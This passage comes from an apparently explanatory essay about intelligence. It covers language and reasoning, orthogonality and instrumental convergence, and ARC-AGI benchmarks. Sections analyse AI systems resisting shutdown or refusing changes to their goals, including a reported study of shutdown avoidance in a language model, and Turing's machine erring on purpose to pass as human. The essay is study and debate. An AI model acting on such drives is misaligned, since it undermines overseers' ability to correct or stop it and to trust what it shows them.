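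These results are strong evidence that arithmetic doesn't depend on grammar for its structure each time an adult calculates. They are weaker evidence about language as a whole, because the men still knew what many words meant. All three could match most spoken and written words to pictures, and they read and wrote numerals well. Negarestani could point out that numerals are public symbols whose rules the men had learned from other people.

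Other patients do worse. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that earlier studies consistently found the most severe problems with numbers in people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. But a large stroke can damage several abilities at once, even if none of them depends on the others. Three clear exceptions therefore matter more than the general pattern in judging whether adults need grammar to calculate.

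*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe language impairments who could still plan, find their way around, reason about causes, solve logical problems and work out what someone else believed. Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that reasoning is separate from language. The areas that respond when someone understands or produces sentences, in speech or writing, don't respond to mathematics. Demanding problems and reasoning about other people engage different networks.

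Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language isn't necessary for any tested form of thought, at least in mature brains. They call the evidence about its role in children's development complex and controversial. The evidence from patients barely tests Negarestani's claim about acquisition, because every patient had spoken for decades before losing language. It does rule out one simple reason for believing him, that thinking is just silent speech.

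### Adults who never learned a shared language

Researchers need people who grew up without a language to find out what language contributes. Such people are rare, and deliberately depriving a child of language would be unethical. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who could not hear Spanish and had never had a chance to learn a sign language. These "homesigners" communicate with relatives and friends through gestures they developed themselves.

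Earlier studies had found that the Pirahã and the Mundurukú, two Amazonian peoples whose languages have few or no exact number words, had trouble with exact large numbers. Those studies couldn't show whether the cause was the language or a way of life in which exact numbers rarely matter. The four homesigners in the study lived among people who count, had jobs, earned money and could compare the values of notes and coins.

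Spaepen and colleagues compared them with four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language. In the matching tasks, participants had to produce the same number of discs or knocks as the experimenter. In the estimation task, they saw a card for one or two seconds and reported how many things were on it.

| Percentage of exactly correct answers | Homesigners | Unschooled hearing adults | Deaf signers |
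|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one to three items | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Matching more than three items | 33 | 91 | 94 |
| Estimating more than three items at a glance | 31 | 34 | 50 |

In the estimation task, nobody had time to count, and the homesigners did about as well as the hearing adults. They fell far behind when the others could count. Even with unlimited time to look at a card, the homesigners, who could not count, gave the exact number for only 44 per cent of the larger sets, though their answers were usually close.

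The homesigners lacked a reliable way to find the exact number of objects in a set, but they understood that the set had one. The experimenter put objects in a box, held up fingers to show how many there were, and then stirred the contents, added something or took something away. The homesigners repeated the original gesture 97 per cent of the time when the number stayed the same, and never when it changed. When it changed, they adjusted their answer in the right direction in more than nine cases out of ten.

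They may have lacked a tool that language usually supplies. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that a memorised list of number words may be essential, but also mention other features of language and aids such as tally marks and the abacus. A shepherd who cuts a notch for every sheep can tell in the evening whether one is missing, even if she has no word for 40. If notches would have been enough, the result is stronger evidence that people need stable symbols than that they need conversation.

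Keeping track of smaller quantities does not seem to require language. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reviews studies in which infants, monkeys, fish and horses could track sets of one to three. However, its title reports a disadvantage for deaf children who learned language late, so late exposure may affect even abilities that other species have without words.

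*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* bears more closely on Negarestani's concern. Someone who understands false belief knows, for instance, that a man who didn't see his wife move the keys will look for them in the old place. The study reports that adult homesigners had not gained this understanding from seeing and taking part in social life, although they mix readily with friends and strangers. This suggests that company alone doesn't teach people that beliefs can be wrong, and that language helps them learn this. It is the best evidence here for Negarestani's view. But people who misjudge what someone else believes may still be able to notice their own mistakes. In the number study, the homesigners changed their gestures when the contents of the box changed, so they treated what they signed as something that could be right or wrong.

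The homesigners are also a problem for any strong version of Negarestani's claim. They hold jobs, manage money and deal with unfamiliar people and situations. If general intelligence required a conventional language, they would lack it, which is a good reason to reject the requirement. Negarestani could answer that homesign is itself a small public language, in which relatives can misunderstand and correct each other. That answer is reasonable, but it greatly lowers the requirement, to a few people and some gestures they have worked out between them.

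### A mostly solitary problem-solver

Unlike homesigners, who have families, most octopuses live largely alone, and a typical mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so she can't teach her young anything. In 2009 Julian Finn and two colleagues described more than 20 veined octopuses that they had watched for over 500 hours under water off Indonesia. Some octopuses stacked coconut half-shells that people had thrown into the sea, sat on top and walked across the seabed on stiffened arms, carrying the stack beneath them. The shells gave little protection on the way and made walking awkward, but they became useful later, when an octopus put two halves together and hid inside.

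The behaviour probably began with large clam shells, so the octopuses may not have invented all of it. But they had adapted it to coconut shells, which people had only recently made common, and they accepted an immediate disadvantage in order to have shelter later. They did this without anyone explaining it to them.

This is evidence that flexible problem solving can exist with very little social life and no language. It makes Negarestani's distinction harder to draw, because carrying a shelter for later use is more than a fixed response to what is in front of the animal. It doesn't refute him, since he would class what the octopus does as intelligent behaviour, and it doesn't show whether an octopus can tell that something only looks like a shell.

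The octopus also shows what a community adds, because whatever one octopus discovers is likely to die with it and its offspring have to start again. Fedorenko and colleagues think language is mainly a powerful way to pass on knowledge, and that alone could explain why humans succeed at so many more kinds of task. If so, language and community make an intelligence much more general. Whether they are necessary depends partly on how broad an intelligence must be to count as general.

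### Language models and reasoning without words

The success of language models can't settle the disagreement between Land and Negarestani, because both can explain it. The models answer questions across a vast range of subjects without having grown up among speakers, but they learned from an enormous record of people explaining, arguing and correcting each other. Negarestani can say that a model inherits the results of a community's reasoning, while Land can say that a statistical process turned those results into abilities without joining the community.

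Many language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues published a model that can instead do part of its reasoning without words. Before it produces the next word, it can run the same layers repeatedly on its internal vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the state of its calculation. It did better on several reasoning tests with more repetitions.

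Like the aphasia studies, this result shows only that a system that already has language need not put every step into words. Geiping and colleagues trained the model on text, so its vectors may depend on distinctions it got from human writing. It also isn't clear what the vectors represent. They could contain something like sentences even if people can't read them.

Some small systems can solve puzzles without any training on text. In *Less is More*, also from 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only about 7 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, on Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. The network starts with a guess and repeatedly revises both the guess and its internal vectors. It solved about 45 per cent of the test puzzles in the original version of ARC.

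Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks to solve sudoku and mazes without language, which counts against the idea that abstract puzzles require it. We can infer little from this about general intelligence, because each network can do only its own kind of puzzle. People also invented the puzzles and supplied the correct answers during training, so the networks never had to work out what counts as a solution.

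### What would settle the matter

The best test would be a broadly capable system that had learned without human language or other agents. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported a partial example, Dreamer, a learning program that used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. In the video game Minecraft, it learned to collect diamonds without any human examples. But it learned each task from scratch, using rewards that people had specified. The learning method worked across many tasks, but no single trained system could do them all.

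Researchers would need one system that learned alone in a varied world and then faced unfamiliar tasks. They could test, without asking it anything, whether it distinguishes appearance from reality. For example, they could change the lighting so that ripe fruit looks unripe. A system that goes only by appearances will leave the fruit alone, while one that carries it into daylight before deciding is checking whether the fruit is really unripe, even if it has no words for appearance and reality.

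They would also have to train similar systems in groups that could communicate, and give the solitary system as much experience and computing time as a whole group. Otherwise a group might perform better simply because it had more chances to learn.

If the solitary system did as well as the groups across a wide range of new tasks, Negarestani would have to give up the claim that general intelligence, meaning success at many kinds of task, needs a community. He could still deny that the system had concepts, but he would then have to explain what it couldn't do without them.

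Suppose instead that solitary systems kept failing at certain tasks, and that communication solved the problem when extra experience did not. Land would have to accept that communication is more than a local human habit. He could still reply to Negarestani if the successful groups exchanged signals like prices, which coordinated their actions but weren't used to justify or challenge anything. General intelligence would then need a community but not the space of reasons. Negarestani's view would gain real support only if the groups succeeded because their members could question messages and withdraw them when an objection was good.

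Roden could accept any of these results, because he denies only that philosophers can know them in advance. If even one solitary system succeeded, it would refute the claim that a community is necessary. Failures would be less conclusive, because they might only show that nobody had yet found the right design.

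## Whether goals, drives and values come with intelligence

Even a machine that learned everything on its own would need a goal before anyone could say it had succeeded. In fiction, and in much serious writing about AI, such a machine also wants to survive, become more intelligent and take control. People have general intelligence and often want these things, but that doesn't show that the desires come with the intelligence. Several philosophers have argued for a connection without relying on the human example, and their arguments are much stronger for some of these traits than for others.

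### Any goal with any intelligence

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom named the thesis in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". Gallow (2024) illustrates it in *Instrumental Divergence* with a machine that could be as intelligent as you like and still want only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

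In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. One of his examples is AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI predicts and plans the same way no matter what it is rewarded for, so changing the reward changes its goal without making it less capable. Nobody could build AIXI, so Armstrong also argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals. A simpler example is a chess program designed to lose as quickly as possible, which could use almost all the code of one designed to win.

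This establishes much less than people sometimes infer from it. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* separates the claim that intelligence could in principle go with any motive from the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between the two. A person can both speak fluent Latin and collect beer mats, but we can't infer from this how many Latin speakers collect them. Gallow notes that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random. It may also want nothing at all, as seems true of the software that already directs air traffic.

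### Means that serve many goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to develop the same basic drives. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. His list of shared means includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of π can't continue after someone switches it off. It will calculate fewer digits if someone changes its goal to making paperclips, and more if it has more processors.

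This argument doesn't require the machine to fear death or enjoy power, so it is the best reason to expect such behaviour from a mind unlike ours. But Gallow points out that Bostrom infers what an agent will try to get from what would be useful for it to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, yet he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible shouldn't redesign its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

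Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire such things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. That is only partly right. A more capable agent is less likely to fail at what it attempts, whatever it wants, though it may still object to the time the attempt takes.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one common account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Seizing a power station might help the π machine compared with doing nothing but hinder it compared with continuing to calculate. Sharadin doubts that either this kind of account or one based on how well an act fits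 a goal supports the dangerous kind of convergence.

### Choosing desires at random

Gallow tests how much convergence follows from rationality alone. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He gives each way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia wants it, chosen independently of the others. Then he describes a decision and works out how likely each option is to suit her best.

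For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. No option can therefore have more than an even chance of being her favourite, since it would have to beat every other option. With three or more options, though, the chances needn't be equal. Suppose one option leads to a known outcome, while each of the other two is a gamble with four equally likely outcomes. A gamble's value is the average of its outcomes' values, so it is less likely to be extreme than the value of a single outcome. If the outcomes' values are drawn at random from a bell curve, the known outcome will be best about 40 per cent of the time and each gamble about 30 per cent. Gallow describes this as a bias towards leaving less to chance.

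When one decision leads to another, Sia is also biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. In Gallow's example, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. With ten prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she has a nine in ten chance of waiting on the first day.

The other bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia will choose between *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her present desires, she can choose whichever she now prefers. Gallow allows that she might also care about the change itself, but she is still more likely to refuse it than accept it. If all the random numbers come from the same bell curve, she refuses two times out of three, because she is comparing the better of two outcomes with a single one.

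Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't predict what she will choose afterwards. Having more choices is also not the same as staying alive. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible futures come after the first shot, so a Sia with random desires will probably play.

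He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. An act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Gallow's result depends heavily on using random numbers to set Sia's desires. Someone who wants digits of π cares about a pattern that many possible worlds share. Sia may love a world with a million digits and a lamp switched on, but hate the same world with the lamp off. Hardly any of her possible desires resemble a goal that an engineer would give a machine. Gallow therefore refutes the claim that Bostrom's whole list follows from rationality when we know nothing about an agent's desires. The list could still hold for the goals developers actually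 produce. Defending it would take evidence about those goals, which is the kind of work Gallow recommends.

Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue it. This argument works well for an agent whose goal simply fades, but less well for one that can see the change coming. While the π machine still has the goal of computing digits, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal to making paperclips.

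Sometimes the same reasoning favours changing a goal. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand one, and pressing that one changes her back. She can't press the left-hand button even once without giving up her goal. Whether preserving a goal is the best way to achieve it depends on the details of the case.

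### Land's argument for intelligence as the real goal

Land thinks that Bostrom and Omohundro have the order backwards. In posts on his blog Xenosystems, especially "Will-to-Think", he treats the supposed means as the only real ends. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. To pursue any goal, an agent has to think about how to reach it.
2. Greater intelligence would help it think better, so every agent has a reason to seek more intelligence.
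3. Final goals have no other source. Nature has only ever produced them by exaggerating something that began as a means.
4. An agent intelligent enough to examine its own goals would see this.
5. Intelligence is therefore the real end, and a reflective machine would pursue it for its own sake.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps. Something can be necessary for every goal without being the ultimate goal, as breathing is for humans. A machine that valued intelligence only as a means to making paperclips would stop improving itself once another hour of thought would add fewer paperclips than an hour of making them. That might take billions of years, and until then the machine might behave exactly like one that valued thinking for its own sake. The second step is also too strong, because a goal that requires some intelligence, such as fetching the milk, may not require more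 than the agent already has.

The third step is partly true. Curiosity probably helped our ancestors find food, and people now study prime numbers for pleasure. But evolution also gave people a taste for sugar and an attachment to their children. At most, these examples show that means can become ends, not that intelligence is special in this respect. People also usually keep a goal after learning where it came from; parents who read about evolution, for example, still love their children.

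Land's other argument adapts a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want people to die. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't predict. Land argues that refusing this pill means trusting something else over intelligence as a guide to what is right, and that nobody can defend that choice without relying on intelligence.

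However, Gandhi can use the intelligence he already has to decide that the pill is too risky. He could look for a slower method that lets him examine each change before making the next. Similarly, a surgeon can think carefully and still turn down a drug that would double her memory but might make her indifferent to her patients.

### Would selection favour it anyway?

Land's defenders can give up the claim that a superintelligent paperclip maker is impossible. They argue that it would lose to competitors that valued intelligence for its own sake. Suppose two rivals double whatever they invest each year, but one spends 1 per cent of its resources on paperclips every year before investing the rest. After 100 years it will have just over a third as much as the other, and after 1,000 years less than a 20,000th as much.

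The obvious answer is that an intelligent paperclip maker would wait, putting everything into growth until it had no rivals left and only then making paperclips. Defenders reply that keeping the goal is a burden, because the machine has to work out what "paperclip" means each time its understanding of physics changes. That could take some effort, but for a huge machine it might be a tiny share of the total, and nobody has measured it. Defenders add that even a machine with no rivals left would have to keep thinking to prevent new ones from appearing. That gives it another use for intelligence, but it could still want paperclips.

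Selection doesn't reliably favour intelligence, as the long survival of cyanobacteria shows. Competition between machines might reward fast copying, or just enough intelligence to hold on to a power supply.

Even if Land's defenders are right about who would win, their prediction about the survivors doesn't show that every agent really wants intelligence, or that any agent ought to want it. The 2025 essay in Triple Ampersand criticizes this inference as "the promotion of destiny into warrant".

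### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

If intelligence and goals are the two axes of a graph, orthogonality means that an agent can move along either axis without moving along the other. Land calls his alternative a diagonal. Jessica Taylor, who credits Land with inspiring many of her ideas, defends a position between orthogonality and Land's view in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same values.

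Taylor mainly attacks what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of orthogonality, the view that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no special difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. One of her objections is that inconsistent preferences are hard to combine with high intelligence, because an intelligent agent would tend to get rid of them. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader could keep offering it swaps until it had no money left.

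Another objection is that agents describe their goals using concepts that they revise as they learn. Someone who wants to save souls and then stops believing in souls has to decide what, if anything, she wanted all along. Taylor thinks even "paperclip" would come to seem an unnatural category to a mind that saw the world in terms of fundamental physics. She knows of no satisfactory general method for translating old goals into new concepts.

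Taylor also questions whether agents have a separate part for values. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet, or he may think rain likely and mind getting wet less. His behaviour fits both descriptions. Taylor argues that observers can often redescribe a difference in belief as a difference in values. Since intelligence changes beliefs, she concludes that we shouldn't expect values to stay completely fixed. She admits that this argument is weaker than the one about consistency.

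Taylor's model of what happens instead is logical induction, in which a program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it proves more theorems. Some statements can never be proved or disproved from the program's starting assumptions. The probabilities it assigns to these have to become consistent with its other probabilities, but they don't have to reach any particular value. She expects something similar to happen to an agent's goals as it thinks.

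This is more plausible than either extreme, though it leaves many questions open. Consistency restricts the form of a goal much more than its content, so a perfectly consistent agent could still want only paperclips. New concepts also often leave goals unchanged. People were just as thirsty after learning that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about three degrees apart, which would put her very close to Land, but she says the question behind that number is unclear. Wei Dai replied that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those are ours, trying to give machines the right values matters as much as ever.

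Taylor's argument also complicates the charge of anthropomorphism. She doubts that human brains divide neatly into beliefs and values, since people change what they care about by talking and reflecting. If she is right, the machine with brilliant plans and a fixed goal is less like a human than like the agents of decision theory, whose preferences theorists specify separately from their beliefs.

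### Goals that are open to reasons

Negarestani also expects an intelligent machine to revise its goals, but through argument. As Le describes his view, minds can adopt standards that nature didn't give them, and a community of reasoners can then revise those standards. Negarestani thinks that pursuing goals in an organised way already takes self-knowledge, and that a machine that truly reasons must be able to question its goals in dialogue. If a machine is asked why it is filling a valley with paperclips and can only repeat that this is its goal, it hasn't given a reason. On Negarestani's account, a reasoner must be able to defend the goal, change it or give it up.

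This differs from Land's pill, which might change Gandhi's values without giving him any reason to change them. But it is a demanding condition, since two chess players can argue intelligently for hours about the best move without asking whether winning is worthwhile. A machine might likewise give excellent reasons for its claims about bridges, medicines and its own mistakes without ever doubting its final goal. Negarestani could say that such a machine doesn't fully reason, but it would still succeed at many kinds of task, so it would be generally intelligent in the ordinary sense.

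Openness to reasons doesn't guarantee that a machine will share our values. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to question whether intelligence can be combined with any goal. In it, a man cares about the quality of his future experiences, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day.

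Many people think this man is making a mistake. If they are right, and sufficiently intelligent agents notice such mistakes and correct them, some goals are unstable at high levels of intelligence. But correcting him would only make him care about Tuesdays as well. He could remain entirely selfish. To persuade him to care about other people, someone would need a reason that he was bound to accept, whatever he already wanted. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons exist.

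If people could persuade a machine to give up a bad goal, someone might also persuade it to give up a good one. Negarestani also doesn't claim that reasoners will agree on present human values, since he thinks people have to revise those too. At most, his view implies that humans and machines could challenge each other's goals, which would be valuable even if they never agreed.

### Drives in language models

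Researchers can test some of these claims on language models, though the models' behaviour can be hard to interpret. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that a language model's apparent attempts to avoid being shut down came from ambiguous instructions about what to prioritise rather than from a drive to survive. The result doesn't rule out such a drive in other or later models, but it shows that an observer can mistake an attempt to finish a task for a wish to stay alive.

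Training could also supply human drives directly. Language models learn from memoirs, war reports and novels in which robots plead for their lives. A model trained to continue such writing may, in a similar situation, act like a character who resists being switched off. Its training text would then be a reason to expect resistance from that model, but the resistance wouldn't show that a general intelligence trained differently would do the same, or that the model felt any fear.

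Researchers could try to separate these explanations by varying the scenario. If a model resists shutdown only in order to finish its work, it should stop resisting when another system is ready to take over. If it is imitating stories, changing the scenario so that it no longer resembles one should have more effect than providing a replacement. Resistance in every version, even after clear instructions to allow the shutdown, would be better evidence of a drive to survive. Researchers would still need to find out whether the drive came from human writing or from rewards during training.

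### Which traits have an argument behind them

The traits that people attribute to a general intelligence have very different kinds of support.

| Trait | Argument that doesn't rely on human psychology | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its present goals | A changed agent would probably do less for those goals | Sometimes changing a goal is the best way to achieve it |
| Staying in operation | An agent that no longer exists can't act | The task may be short, or another system may finish it |
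| Becoming more intelligent | Better plans help with many goals | Improvement takes time and has unpredictable results |
| Gaining resources and power | They make more plans possible | Getting them may cost more than it's worth |
| Valuing intelligence for its own sake | Competition might favour agents that do | Wanting intelligence only as a means might work just as well |
| Fear of death, resentment or love of domination | None of the arguments above | The case rests on analogy with people, unless training supplies the trait |

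The drive to keep one's goals has the best support, since Gallow finds a bias towards keeping them in many decisions even when desires are random. The cases for drives towards survival, self-improvement and power depend more on what the agent wants and on its situation.

Enjoying power over others is easy to confuse with seeking power as a means to something else. Humans evolved in groups where status affected who ate and who had children, which may be why some of them enjoy ruling others. A machine without that history could take over a power station because it needed electricity, and have no interest in the people who worked there. While it needed the electricity, it could be just as dangerous as a machine that wanted to rule. But it might leave if offered a better supply elsewhere, and a machine that wanted to rule wouldn't.

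## Whether tests reward generality or resemblance to humans

Observers can misjudge a machine's abilities as easily as its goals. A machine may score poorly on a test because it lacks a general ability, or only because it differs from the people the examiners had in mind. It may also score well by imitating people who have the ability, without having it itself. Negarestani's complaint that tests for AGI take present-day humans as their benchmark is truer of some tests than of others.

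### The imitation game and the seagull test

Alan Turing proposed the most famous test in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine she can't see, and tries to work out which is which. If she often gets it wrong, the machine has done well at what Turing called the imitation game. This format removes some requirements specific to humans, since a machine can't lose because of its voice or looks.

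Other human traits still affect the result of Turing's test. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing explained that a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. A machine that showed greater skill by answering instantly and correctly would therefore do worse on the test.

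Turing recognised that machines might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do. He replied that this need not worry anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well. On this view, a machine that fails the game could still be intelligent, even though success is good evidence of intelligence.

In a 1990 paper, "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test", the cognitive scientist Robert French argues that a machine would need humanlike intelligence to pass the Turing test. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that a machine can fly if observers who track it by radar can't tell it from a seagull. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail. Anything that passed could certainly fly, but it would also have to fly like a seagull.

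French thought typed questions could expose equally irrelevant differences. An interrogator might ask how well "Flugblogs" would work as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a glamorous film star. She could ask a hundred people the same questions beforehand and see which player's answers were closer to theirs. People answer by drawing on many associations that they couldn't list, such as the "ugly" in "Flugly". French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, and that the game therefore detects human intelligence, shaped by a particular culture.

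He probably overestimated how much experience the answers require, since language models have absorbed many human associations from text alone. His main point has held up better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the imitation game with five-minute conversations. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36 per cent of the time without that role. The role made the model seem more like a person but gave it no significant new abilities.

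### Puzzles without words

Chollet's ARC-AGI series avoids most of French's objection. Each puzzle uses a rule the solver has not seen before and requires only core knowledge, such as the difference between inside and outside.

In the first version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how one grid in each pair becomes the other, and applies the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines cross a black background, and the black cells inside any fully closed loop turn yellow. Puzzles in the second version, from March 2025, combine several steps. In one, a small key shows shapes with different numbers of holes, each in its own colour, and the solver gives each larger shape the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. People take about 30 seconds over a typical puzzle from the first version and about five minutes over one from the second.

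The third version consists of games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes their grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. In the game tu93, for instance, the player moves through something like a maze, with guards and moving patrols, and has to learn by trial and error how they behave and what counts as winning.

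The designers excluded numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go" from the games. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help. In these respects the games depend much less on human life than Turing's conversations did. But the designers still rely on people when deciding which games to keep.

### Keeping only what people can solve

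Ten members of the public tried each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3. The designers kept a game only if at least two testers, working independently, completed every level the first time they played it. Otherwise they revised the game or dropped it. They also required that random moves complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the opening levels, which were deliberately easy. The Foundation tested 414 candidates on 486 people and ended up with 135 games, though not all the others were too hard.

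No rule kept a game because machines could solve it and people couldn't. To see how this can affect scores, suppose a person and a machine each attempt 100 puzzles. Both solve 40 of them, only the person solves another 25, only the machine solves a different 25, and neither solves the last 10, so each solves 65. If an examiner then removes every puzzle the person failed, the person scores 100 per cent on the remaining 65 and the machine scores 62 per cent. If the examiner instead kept only the puzzles the machine solved, the scores would be reversed.

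The series also selects for tasks that are hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, notes that each version responds to weaknesses that progress on the previous one revealed. Very low scores at launch are therefore partly a result of the design.

The Foundation designs the tests this way to measure the "residual gap" between present AI and human-level AGI, which puzzles that only machines can solve don't help measure. The purpose is reasonable, and closing such a gap is a real change. But a wide gap can't show that people are more general than machines, because nobody has measured what machines can solve that people can't.

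The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least one person solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones that count towards official scores. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. Across all the public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

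### Scoring against human play

ARC-AGI-3 also uses people to set the scale. For each level, the Foundation finds the median number of actions among people who completed it, divides this by the machine's number of actions, and squares the result. If the median is 10, a machine that takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent for that level. The Foundation normally stops a run at five times the human median to save money. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100 per cent.

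The median leaves out everyone who got stuck, so a score of 100 per cent represents a typical successful player rather than a typical person. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

The forum critic momom2 says in *momom2's shortform* that the method guarantees high human scores and hides superhuman ones, and compares it to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That comparison is unfair, because the Foundation published its rules and the average tester scored only 48 per cent. But momom2 is right that the method hides superhuman performance. In one set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had to report this separately because the score could not show it.

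Actions are also the only resource that affects the score. Neither machines nor people lose points for thinking longer between moves, though people have a time limit. Counting money instead would change the comparison greatly. One of Astra's runs on the 55 semi-private games, which the Foundation uses for official scores, cost $17,332, or about $315 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they won. Astra learned from less experience but cost something like twenty times as much, so whether it learned more efficiently than people depends on which resource the examiner counts.

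### From half a per cent to 100

When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. The best score rose to 30.16 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model with different harnesses, the software that presents a test to a model and handles its memory, tools and actions. ARC Prize's *Results* added several scores close to 100 in November.

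| Date (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 |

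The November list doesn't name a harness. Its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so the newer scores probably come from that harness too.

### Handicap or help?

The dispute over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI tried to find out why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old material with compaction, which summarises a long record so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a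 sixth as much.

A chess player who had a list of the moves so far but couldn't remember why she made any of them might still play well, but nobody would consider her results a fair measure of her chess. The people who tested the games played with their memories intact.

ARC Prize initially defended its approach, saying that official scores leave out each company's own settings to keep comparisons between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since September it has published scores both with and without such settings. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

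Astra's results at different settings support OpenAI's view that forgetting was the main obstacle. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on reasoning effort. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning effort set to "none". If working out the games had been the main difficulty, extra reasoning should have made a large difference with both harnesses.

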